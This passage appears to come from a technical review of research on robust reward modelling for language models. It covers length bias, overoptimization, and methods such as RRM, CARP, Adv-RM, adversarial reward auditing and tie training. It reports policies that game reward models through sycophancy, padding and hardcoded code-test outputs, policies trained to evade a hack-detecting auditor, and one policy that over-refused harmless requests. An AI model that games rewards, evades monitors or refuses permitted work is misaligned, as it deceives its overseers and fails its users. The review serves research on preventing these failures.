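Liu and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward model's rankings of responses. They compared the policies with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark whose length-controlled win rate adjusts for the advantage of longer answers. That rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%, and the average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Without the adjustment, the win rate rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%.

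Much of this improvement didn't require an assumption about unnamed biases. ODIN, which learns a separate score for length and discards it, achieved more than three-quarters of RRM's gain, with a length-controlled win rate of 48.29%. The ties also mattered less than the theory suggests, since RRM still reached 51.73% without them.

A planted bias provides better evidence. The researchers added a stock opening phrase to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They later added it at random to new responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, although its training method did not identify the phrase as spurious. This shows that the method can weaken a bias that nobody has specified, at least when the feature is worthless under every prompt.

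### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) uses the same assumption without swapping responses. Its method, CARP, measures how well a decoder can reconstruct the prompt from a response. The prompt is easier to reconstruct from an answer about lentil soup than from generic compliments.

1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them written by different language models. These responses share a subject but vary in style, so the effects of style should average out.
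2. Convert each response into a list of numbers, u, that records its 192 most active features inside a language model.
3. Train a linear decoder to predict x, the language model's internal representation of the prompt, as Lu + b. L and b are the decoder's learned parameters.
4. Score a response by its reconstruction error, s = ‖Lu + b − x‖², so that a lower score means a closer match to the prompt.

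The decoder then stays fixed while the reward model trains on the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

where k sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the reward model currently scores both responses equally. If the chosen response has the lower error and the correction is −1, the pair pulls on the model with a strength of 0.73. If the chosen response has the higher error and the correction is +1, the strength is only 0.27. The reward model therefore learns more from choices that agree with the decoder. Lu and colleagues show that a reward model that fit this loss perfectly would equal the ordinary reward minus k × s.

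They also prove that, with enough data, the decoder's predictions depend very little on artifacts. The proof assumes that artifacts are independent of the prompt. But if all the language models answer how-to questions with numbered steps, the decoder can learn to use numbered steps as a sign that the prompt was a how-to question.

CARP raised Gemma-2-9B's RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%, while RRM, retrained on the same data, reached 85.93%. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, RRM scored higher, at 75.51% to CARP's 74.54%. CARP had a clearer effect on length preference. Given a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, the ordinary 9B model favored one length about three-quarters of the time, while CARP chose each about half the time.

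Lu and colleagues also tested the decoder on its own, using 300 preference pairs. It gave the chosen response a lower error than a wordier or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but a lower error than the rejected response only 48.7% of the time, about chance. They interpret this as a sign that the score complements human preferences rather than copying them, but one would expect the same result from a score that contains no information about quality. On the mathematics pairs, the decoder gave the chosen solution the lower error only 47% of the time.

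In one example from Lu and colleagues, the question is whether tacos are Mexican. The chosen response says they are, but adds that some places call them burritos. The decoder can't penalize that mistake because it is on topic. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score may reward relevant falsehoods.

The example also shows how strong the correction is. The chosen response has an error of 0.7713, and its gushing rewrite has an error of 0.7767. With k set to 64,000, the value used for the 9B model, that gap becomes a difference of 346 points of reward. A lead of five points already implies a 99% chance of winning. If gaps of this size are typical, a reward model that fit the loss perfectly would follow the decoder in almost every comparison and identify the preferred response about half the time. CARP's high accuracy would then depend on training stopping well short of a perfect fit.

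### Refusals that look off topic

A brief refusal contains almost no information about the request, while a harmful answer may repeat it in detail. The decoder therefore tends to favor the harmful answer. If the annotator chose the refusal, the correction is large and positive. This brings the loss close to zero, so the reward model learns almost nothing from the choice.

Lu and colleagues noticed that safe refusals can look off topic, so they added a threshold. When the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005, they switch off the correction and train on the pair normally. This affects about 7% of training pairs. With the 2B model, safety accuracy was 83.24% for ordinary training and 79.05% for CARP. CARP's accuracy fell to 65.68% when they raised the threshold to 1.0, which leaves the correction on for nearly every pair. The threshold isn't defined in terms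 of refusals, but the researchers needed to know that refusals were genuine to see why it was necessary.

RRM creates a similar problem. Suppose one response explains how to poison someone and another declines to. If RRM pairs both with a question about gardening, it labels them a tie. If it compares the poisoning instructions with an off-topic response to the original request, it labels the instructions the winner, even though the annotator rejected them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest filtering the new pairs with a safety model, or with AI feedback based on rules about safety, style and factuality. Both remedies require someone to specify genuine features.

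*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that specifies genuine features from the start. Crome asks a language model which qualities matter, then has it write better and worse versions of responses on each quality. It also adds examples labelled as ties, made by pairing responses with irrelevant questions. The table shows safety accuracy on RewardBench for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. A pairwise model reads both responses together, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately.

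| Study | Type of reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | Study's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pairwise | 78.5% | 83.9% | RRM |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Pairwise | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% (Crome) |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% (Crome) |
| Lu and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% (CARP) |

RRM's effect on safety is mixed. In Srivastava and colleagues' six comparisons, which include other language models, it raised safety accuracy in four, lowered it in one and barely changed it in the other. Crome beat RRM on safety in all six. The ties contributed to Crome's overall accuracy, but its gains don't show that keeping only what depends on the prompt is enough, because Crome also relies on a language model to judge which features are genuine.

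### Courtesy, honesty and legibility

People may want a response to be courteous, honest and easy to read whatever they ask. Keeping only what depends on the prompt treats a preference for these qualities the same way as a bias towards length.

The calculation is the same for courtesy as for length. RRM's ties shrink a fixed bonus for either one, and the loophole for on-topic responses applies to both, so the swapped pairs don't train the reward model to treat them differently.

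Honesty depends only partly on the prompt. The prompt determines whether a true statement answers the question, but an invented citation is dishonest under any prompt. If RRM pairs an unrelated question with two responses, one with a real citation and one with an invented citation, it labels them a tie. CARP's decoder may be able to reconstruct the prompt equally well from either response.

Preferences about legibility also depend only partly on the prompt. Numbered steps suit a recipe better than a condolence letter, and a method that keeps prompt-dependent features can keep that distinction. But people prefer clear sentences to garbled ones in both, and if we assume that preferences independent of the prompt are spurious, this one counts as an artifact.

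Mao and colleagues propose a milder method that has the same difficulty. They divide a response's lead over its rival into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. For example, if a response leads by 3 points with its own prompt and by 1 point with another equally likely prompt, the prompt-free lead is 2 points. They treat a large prompt-free lead as prejudice and postpone training on pairs that have one. An abusive response should lose by a wide margin under any prompt, so this method could postpone the comparisons that teach the model to reject abuse.

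One defense is that the reward model may not need to teach courtesy or legibility, because a policy usually starts out with both and the penalty for drifting from the starting model helps preserve them. This defense is weaker for honesty, since language models can invent facts and citations before any training on the reward.

### Flattery that fits the prompt

A bias can also depend on the prompt, in which case this assumption wrongly classes it as a genuine feature. A remark like "What a great question!" fits almost any prompt, so swapping prompts can show that it is an artifact. But suppose a user describes a plan for a bakery that delivers by bicycle, and the response calls bicycle delivery a brilliant idea. That praise fits this prompt and few others. If annotators like it, RRM's graph includes its appeal in the quality signal S. CARP may even favor the praise, because mentioning bakeries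 and bicycles makes the prompt easier to reconstruct.

The same is true of sycophancy more generally, since whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said. Lu and colleagues' rewrites don't show how CARP handles tailored flattery. The instructions were to add things like compliments and polite preambles, and the taco rewrite mostly adds enthusiasm that would suit any popular dish. A policy trained on a reward that penalizes only generic praise could raise its score by making the praise more specific.

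## The case for letting optimization reveal the spurious features

Developers may be able to find spurious features without listing them first by training a policy hard against the reward model and seeing which features it pushes to extremes. If the policy's praise became more and more specific, for example, a developer would soon suspect that the reward model overvalued praise. This method relies on a generic prior that features which grow under this pressure are more likely to be spurious than genuine.

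### Overoptimization curves

The idea goes back to experiments on how policies exploit imperfect rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) wanted to measure the damage this causes, but collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimized against a proxy with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

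The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score eventually fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning as

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here R is the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). At about 2.7 times that value of d, the gold score is back where it started.

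*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that larger policies showed about the same gap between proxy and gold scores as smaller ones. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model let it reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from that model, but did not measurably improve the gold score.

These curves are good evidence that optimization exposes errors, but only the gold score shows the turning point. The gold model also defines what counts as an error, so if it favors long answers, a policy that learns to write longer ones appears to improve.

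The curves also don't show which feature is responsible. The 2024 follow-up studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse, even though length seemed a likely cause because smaller models exaggerated simple features like it more strongly.

### Why growth alone proves nothing

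Suppose a response's reward is the sum of its genuine quality and a spurious part. The two parts are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer generates many responses and keeps the top 1% by reward. The reward has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected responses have an average reward of about 3.77. By symmetry, each part contributes half of this, so genuine quality and the spurious part both rise by about 1.88 standard deviations.

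How much a feature grows under selection doesn't show the developer whether it is spurious. Selection would increase length by the same amount whether length were spurious or people really wanted longer answers.

The result changes if the spurious part has heavier tails, meaning extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. For a simple example, suppose one response in a thousand contains an exploit that sets the spurious part to 10, regardless of quality.

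| Spurious part | Responses kept | Average genuine quality | Average spurious part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Normal | Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Normal, with a rare exploit | Top 1% | 1.72 | 2.72 |
| Normal, with a rare exploit | Top 0.1% | 0.00 | 10.00 |

With the exploit, mild selection still yields mostly good responses. Under harder selection, almost all the selected responses use the exploit, so average quality falls back to its level before selection.

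*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tails of the gap between the goal and the measure determine how badly optimization fails. Under the weak form of Goodhart's law, over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, while under the strong form it does harm. The rare exploit produces the weak form, and would produce the strong form if it also made responses worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more hopeful result for errors that are independent of quality. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, hard enough selection raises expected quality without limit.

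A feature that crowds out everything else, rather than merely growing, could still be genuine, because the example works equally well with the labels swapped. Suppose one response in a thousand solves a problem that the others only discuss, which gives it a genuine quality of 10. The top 0.1% then consists almost entirely of solutions, and the spurious part averages zero.

A developer can still learn something from the distribution of rewards without an outside standard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that if the rewards have light tails, the errors probably do too. Heavy-tailed rewards are harder to interpret, because either errors or real quality could cause the heavy tails.

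Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, use a judge model to test whether growth in reward comes from hacking. They trained models to answer questions about images, using automated rewards. Among the responses that earned more reward than the starting model's, they measured the share that a much larger model judged to be hacks. If this share exceeds the hacking rate among all responses, the extra reward comes disproportionately from hacks. In one experiment on charts, where the reward depended only on format, reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, so reward alone would have overstated the improvement.

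### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to look for errors in the first. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy to write responses that the first model scores high and the second scores low:

1. Take two reward models, R₁ and R₂. In the simulated experiments, they differ only in the random order of their training data.
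2. Give the adversarial policy a reward of R₁ − λR₂ when R₁ is above the average for the starting model's responses to the same prompt, and a much lower reward otherwise. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so a low score from R₂ matters far more than a very high one from R₁.
3. Keep responses for which the disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting model's responses.
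4. Pair each one with a response from the starting model that R₁ scores above average, and label the adversarial response as the loser.
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, retrain the reward model, and repeat the process once.

The method relies on disagreement indicating poor quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 for ordinary responses, but −0.70 for adversarial ones. Disagreement therefore seems informative when it is extreme, but penalizing it throughout training would mostly add noise.

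The search found errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the reward model. Nobody had designed the policy to target these features, so this is strong evidence that optimization can reveal errors that no one has listed.

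Policies could then train on the corrected reward models for up to three times as many steps without reward hacking. In the simulated experiments, their best performance improved only slightly. The whole process took about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar.

Simply training for longer revealed much less. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on an ordinary reward model for three times the optimal number of steps. Only about 8% of its responses produced a pair that the proxy and gold models ranked in opposite orders. Many responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

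### What decides that a response is bad

Adv-RM's standard combines the second reward model's low score with the assumption that the starting model's response is better. Other methods use different standards.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. The Hacker is a policy trained to earn a high reward without being detected. The Auditor is a classifier that uses the reward model's internal representation of a response to estimate the probability that the response is genuine. Its examples of genuine responses are the ones people preferred in the original data, and the researchers also checked these responses against measures of success for each task.

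Not every high-scoring response from the Hacker is an exploit, so the method ranks them by

S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the reward for the Hacker's response exceeds that of the human-preferred response, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether, inside the reward model, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one scores 2, and the Hacker's scores 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's response looks like a better version of what people chose, and S is only 0.2. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8, and the response is likely to become an example of an exploit.

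During policy training, the method multiplies the reward by the Auditor's estimate raised to a power, usually 2. In one test, the average estimate was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. At those values and a power of 2, a genuine response keeps 79% of its reward and an exploit keeps 4%.

This protection transferred between tasks, which is the most relevant result for unnamed biases. Training only on sycophancy reduced average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, and training only on length bias reduced the sycophancy rate from 72.4% to 42.1%. Transfer to cheating on code tests was weaker, as training on sycophancy lowered the cheating rate from 61.3% to 48.2%.

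*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the reward from the trained policy. When training penalizes drift from the starting model with weight β, it multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. A response that became 20 times as likely must therefore have a reward about 3β higher than one whose probability did not change. The method trains a network to pick out the trained policy's response from several written by the starting model, and uses the network's score as the reward.

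It then divides that reward into the contributions of many features. Beigi and colleagues note that the features with the largest contributions would include generally important ones such as helpfulness, so they use 100 to 500 known examples of hacks to find the suspicious ones. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on those examples and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual. For a policy that refused too much, they found 19 such features, including stock refusals and hedging. Penalizing them cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals rose slightly.

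IR³ uses this set of known hacks as its outside standard. As IR³ acknowledges, collecting them requires some idea of what hacking looks like, so the method is less useful for hacks nobody anticipated.

By contrast, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model without an outside standard. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's internal states as input and keeps adjusting it as the policy changes. For each prompt, R2M labels the highest-reward response the winner and the lowest-reward response the loser. If the reward model overvalues flattery, these labels can reinforce the mistake.

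R2M nevertheless raised one policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the average response became shorter. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to information in the policy's internal states. This is plausible, but better prediction of preferences doesn't show that the reward model has dropped a bias those preferences contain.

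InfoRM uses the starting model's responses as its outside standard. Miao and colleagues treat responses that lie far from these in the compressed representation as a sign of hacking. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the starting model's responses vary little. If those responses follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, a typical distance is about 11.3, and the most distant 1% lie beyond about 13.0. The method flags responses beyond that threshold as hacks.

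To check the flags, the researchers had GPT-4 label hacked responses according to common hacking patterns. These responses were consistently outliers across four language models and fifteen datasets. This check can only confirm that the outliers include familiar kinds of hacking. The researchers also trained policies with a penalty on the distance. With Llama2-7B, the resulting policy won 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness prompts against a policy trained with InfoRM and the usual drift penalty. It narrowly beat a policy trained with InfoRM and no penalty, by 28.2% to 24.2%, although its lead was larger on harmlessness prompts.

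### A bias that every reward model shares

Suppose that two reward models give a response the scores

R₁ = quality + b + e₁ and R₂ = quality + b + e₂

where b is a bias they share and e₁ and e₂ are their separate errors. Their disagreement is e₁ − e₂, so b disappears, however large it is. Averaging the scores of many reward models, known as an ensemble, doesn't remove b either. If the separate errors are independent, averaging four models halves their typical size but leaves the shared bias unchanged.

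Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed in practice that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization, especially when their members came from separately pretrained models. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the best policy for the biased reward.

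Adversarial Reward Auditing uses Llama-3.1-8B to compare several methods on biases that reward models may share. Code gaming means passing tests without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training method | Sycophancy rate | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
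| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The ensemble and Adv-RM prevented more than half of the increase in sycophancy, so reward models evidently don't share all of this bias. The two methods prevented less than 40% of the increase in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's remaining failures to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data.

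Auditing did better, but someone had to choose the measures of success that helped define its genuine examples. Without those measures, the Auditor would have to treat every human-preferred response as genuine, including flattering ones. The researchers acknowledge that failures caused by flaws in the preference data may need other remedies.

Using the preferences as the standard has the same weakness. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search for good responses that the reward model scores too low and bad ones that it scores too high. They generate the good responses from a policy aligned with the preference data and the bad ones from a policy trained on the same data with the choices reversed. If annotators favor flattery, the first policy learns to flatter, and the method treats its flattering responses as good.

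Developers can also collect new judgments on whatever the policy produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with a gold reward model as the annotator. Repeated rounds made the reward model more robust, but most of the methods improved less after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. The gold model's choices were correct by definition, whereas real annotators who like flattery could choose it in every round.

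### A better response that looks like an exploit

Suppose the starting model answers every question about a tax form with a general explanation. During training, the policy starts working through the user's own figures instead, which is much more useful. The reward model scores these answers highly, although the preference data contains nothing like them.

Adv-RM would label such an answer the loser if the second reward model gave it a low score despite its quality. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, the answer could have the same reward of 4 and C of 0.1 as the exploit in the earlier example, because working through figures may have little to do with the difference between two general explanations. InfoRM could flag it as an outlier. IR³ would be less likely to penalize it if it shared few features with the known hacks. R2M would reward it, but would also reward an exploit with the same score.

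Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a policy to summarize forum posts without a drift penalty. The policy ended up far from the data but generally performed as well as or better than policies from other leading methods. Distance from familiar responses is therefore a poor proxy for quality.

Their own method, PET, must also avoid rejecting improvements. It trains the reward model to give lower scores to responses that a policy finds by best-of-n sampling, relative to a reference policy's responses, while still predicting the recorded preferences. PET can therefore lower the score of a new kind of answer if no recorded preference supports it. The researchers warn that too much pessimism excludes good policies.

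False alarms also occurred in Adversarial Reward Auditing. At the chosen settings, the Auditor's error rates ranged from 4.4% to 8.6%, and stronger suppression of suspected exploits began to discourage genuine responses. *Steering RL Training* found a similar tradeoff when it penalized code that a monitor had flagged as a hack. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the penalty stopped hacking without hurting performance. Less accurate monitors could still reduce hacking, but coding performance tended to suffer. A person who read the tax answer could overrule a false alarm, but an automatic method would act on it and train the reward model to score the better answer lower.

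## The case for asking people for less than a list of biases

A person who doesn't know which features a reward model overvalues can still see that an answer is better when it works through the user's own tax figures. Several methods ask people for judgments of this kind. Depending on the method, people may say that two responses are equally good, explain a choice, list the qualities they want, or review features that a program found.

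### How spurious weights arise

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) first ask why training rewards spurious features. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that the policy scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. Under that assumption, DPO minimizes the same kind of loss as an ordinary reward model with fixed features.

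For each pair, let c be the winner's lead over the loser on a genuine feature and s its lead on a spurious one. E stands for the average over all pairs. When the predicted leads are small and there is one feature of each kind, the best-fitting weight on the spurious feature is

2 × (E[c²]E[s] − E[cs]E[c]) / (E[c²]E[s²] − E[cs]²)

A spurious weight can arise in two ways. Winners may have more of the spurious feature on average, which makes E[s] positive, and training then raises the weight from its first step. Or winners' lead in the spurious feature may correlate with their lead in the genuine one, which makes E[cs] positive. This correlation can create a weight even if winners and losers have the same average amount of the spurious feature, but the weight is then negative.

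Suppose each pair has a more accurate response and a longer one, so c and s are always 1 or −1. The more accurate response wins 60% of pairs, and in 75% of pairs it is also the longer one.

| How often the longer response wins | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 55% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.53 | −0.27 |

If annotators cared only about accuracy, the longer response would win 55% of pairs (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%), and length would get no weight. At any other win rate, length would get a nonzero weight.

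Moya and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that if E[s] or E[cs] is nonzero, spurious features get some weight unless the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly. This cancellation, which they treat as a coincidence, always happens if annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and the model's features capture everything they care about, because the true weights then fit the choices best and give spurious features such as length no weight. The theorem matters more when those conditions fail. For example, annotators may also value clarity, which the model's features don't capture and longer answers tend to have. The longer response could then win 60% of pairs.

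Theorem 5.3 divides a model's shortfall in a new setting into two parts. One comes from limited data, and its bound roughly halves when the data quadruples. The other comes from the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new setting, and more training data doesn't reduce it. A weight on a spurious feature does no harm while the feature keeps its old relation to quality, but it can do a lot of harm if that relation reverses.

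### Why random labels help

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses to the preference data and picks the "winner" of each pair at random. The loss function stays the same.

Random labels bring the scores of tied responses together because a wrong prediction changes the model more than a right one. Suppose the model scores the longer of two tied responses one point higher. A label favoring the longer response pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27, while a label favoring the shorter one pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. On average, the scores are pushed together with a strength of 0.23, and this push disappears only when they are equal. Changing the weight on accuracy can't close the gap, because the two responses are equally accurate. Training has to reduce the weight on length, or on whatever other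 feature separates the scores, without anyone having to identify that feature.

The next table adds ties to the example in which the longer response wins 60% of ordinary pairs. The tied responses are equally accurate but differ in length.

| Ties as a share of all pairs | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.02 |

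As the weight on length falls, accuracy has to account for more of the choices, so its weight rises. Training only on ties would remove the weight on length entirely, but the model could not learn that accuracy is good.

Ties reduce spurious weights more when the tied responses differ more in their spurious features. If ties make up 30% of the data and their responses differ in these features about as much as those in ordinary pairs, the spurious weights are guaranteed only to fall to 70% of their former size or less. If the average squared difference is five times as large, that limit drops to 32%. Both figures rely on the assumption that adding ties doesn't strengthen whatever drives the spurious weights. When there are several spurious features, the ties also need to vary in how their responses differ. If tied responses differ only in length, some of the weight can move from length to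 a correlated feature such as formatting.

Developers could instead collect pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. This would reduce a length bias faster, but someone would first have to identify length as a bias, and the training could overshoot, as it did for the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. Training on ties stops pushing on the weight for length once that weight reaches zero.

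### Hotels and hidden features

Moya and colleagues tested tie training by having a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating helped determine which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, had a 0.99 correlation with quality during training. The researchers removed or reversed this correlation in the test data. Informative ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality whose irrelevant details were very different, while in less informative ties those details differed little.

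| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of ties added the same amount of data, so the amount of data can't explain the ten-point difference between them in the last column. Some reliance on the irrelevant details probably remains, because a model that ignored them should do equally well in all three tests if the pairs are equally difficult.

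In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the genuine and spurious features together before giving them to a small neural network. When they trained it on ordinary pairs and then reversed the correlation, it was right only about 25% of the time, far worse than guessing. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs made no difference. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once the training set had 32,000 pairs. Ties made little difference in small datasets, where the lack of data was the bigger problem.

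These results are good evidence that ties reduce known biases, but weaker evidence about biases nobody has named, because the researchers knew which features were spurious and built the ties accordingly. When the spurious features are unknown, they suggest pairing responses with unrelated prompts, as RRM does, but they didn't test this. They also say the method still needs testing on natural preference data.

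### Who decides that two responses are equal

When the researchers discussed tie training online, a reader objected that weakening a correlation by changing the data seemed like cheating. The reader also asked how the method would help when a response looks good to a fallible judge but isn't. Finding two equally good responses requires already knowing what is good.

The researchers agreed that tie training doesn't help with that task. They replied that a model can learn a spurious weight even when every recorded preference is correct, and that ties address this problem. They also accepted that if careful inspection is the best judgment available, ties can reduce the weight a model gives to what looks good at a glance, but can't teach it to tell what is good from what looks good on inspection.

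The reward model therefore inherits a judge's mistakes about ties. Suppose a judge thinks that an extra paragraph of padding makes up for a small factual error, and so calls a padded answer with an error equal to a concise answer without one. Random labels then train the reward model to score the two equally, so it learns the same trade-off between length and accuracy that the judge made. Mistakes that even careful annotators share survive for this reason.

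If annotators call two responses equal without checking the facts, some of the "ties" will differ in accuracy, and giving them random labels will also reduce the reward model's weight on accuracy.

When two responses are nearly equal, choosing the label at random keeps a bias toward length out of the label. A small preference for length matters most in these close cases, so a judge who looked harder and tried to pick the slightly better response would often pick the longer one, and training would reinforce the bias.

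Ties could be easy to collect. Developers can let annotators mark two responses as about equally good and keep those pairs instead of discarding them. They can also have a language model rewrite a response in many ways without changing its quality, then have people check the rewrites.

### When the ties come from a known transformation

Ties differ in how much they help, so a developer with a limited budget would want the most helpful ones. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to choose them. One is to estimate how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The other is to train a model on ordinary preferences and use it to score both responses in every candidate tie. The developer then keeps the ties with the largest score gaps, because training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both responses equally.

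The second method is simple and works well in the experiments. The table compares accuracy after training on 500 ties, measured with the correlation reversed. In the emoji task, the safer of two responses is always better, but in the training data it usually also has more emojis.

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

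Ranking ties by score gap doesn't require anyone to name a bias, but building the candidates does. Each candidate came from applying a known transformation to the spurious features of the preferred response in an ordinary pair, and someone had to specify those features to write the transformation. The hotel transformation replaced seven irrelevant fields with those of another hotel, and the emoji transformation deleted every emoji.

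Without a known transformation, the ranking could also backfire. If the candidates are pairs that annotators judged equal, a large gap may mean that the model relies on a spurious feature, or that it has detected a real difference the annotators missed. Choosing the largest gaps would favor both kinds of pair, and random labels on the second kind would teach the model to ignore a genuine feature. The researchers acknowledge that natural preference data will need transformations that preserve quality, and that their study doesn't address how to construct reliable ties.

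### Asking for reasons

Annotators can also help by explaining their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can fit the choices perfectly by favoring red. An annotator who adds "because it picks up the large box" identifies size as the reason without mentioning color.

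The paper's method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason as follows:

1. A language model converts the stated reason into a vector, which gives a direction in the space where the reward model represents each robot movement.
2. The method splits that representation into a part along the direction and a part at right angles to it, and calculates a separate reward from each.
3. Training makes the reward along the direction predict the annotator's choice. In the stricter version, it also pushes the other reward to be equal for both options, so that features unrelated to the reason can't explain the choice.

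The researchers tested this on simulated tasks in which the larger of two cubes was always the same color during training, then swapped colors with the smaller one in the test. ReCouPLe predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the other methods when conditions changed. On new tasks, policies trained on its rewards succeeded up to twice as often.

The qualities of a written answer are often harder to tell apart in words than size and color. An annotator swayed by length may sincerely say that an answer is "more thorough", and a language model's direction for thoroughness may well include length. ReCouPLe would then treat length as part of the reason. It should do better against a bias unrelated to anything annotators say, such as a stock opening phrase.

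### Listing what is wanted

Crome, the method from Srivastava and colleagues that did well on safety, replaces the list of biases with a list of genuine qualities, which a language model writes. The researchers assume that a response has far fewer genuine qualities than spurious ones, and that genuine qualities have a stable relationship to the reward while spurious correlations may change. If so, genuine qualities are easier to list than biases.

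Changing one quality of an answer usually changes other features too. A clearer answer may also be longer, so a reward model trained to prefer the clearer version could learn to prefer length. Crome guards against this by also pairing the same two versions with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. Clarity adds little when the answer is about the wrong subject, so the reward model should learn that the extra length adds little too. This covers side effects that nobody has named, but like RRM, it assumes that quality depends on the prompt.

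Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and its advantage persisted when reward models picked the best of many responses. The second result matters for unnamed biases because a large pool of responses is more likely to contain a rare exploit.

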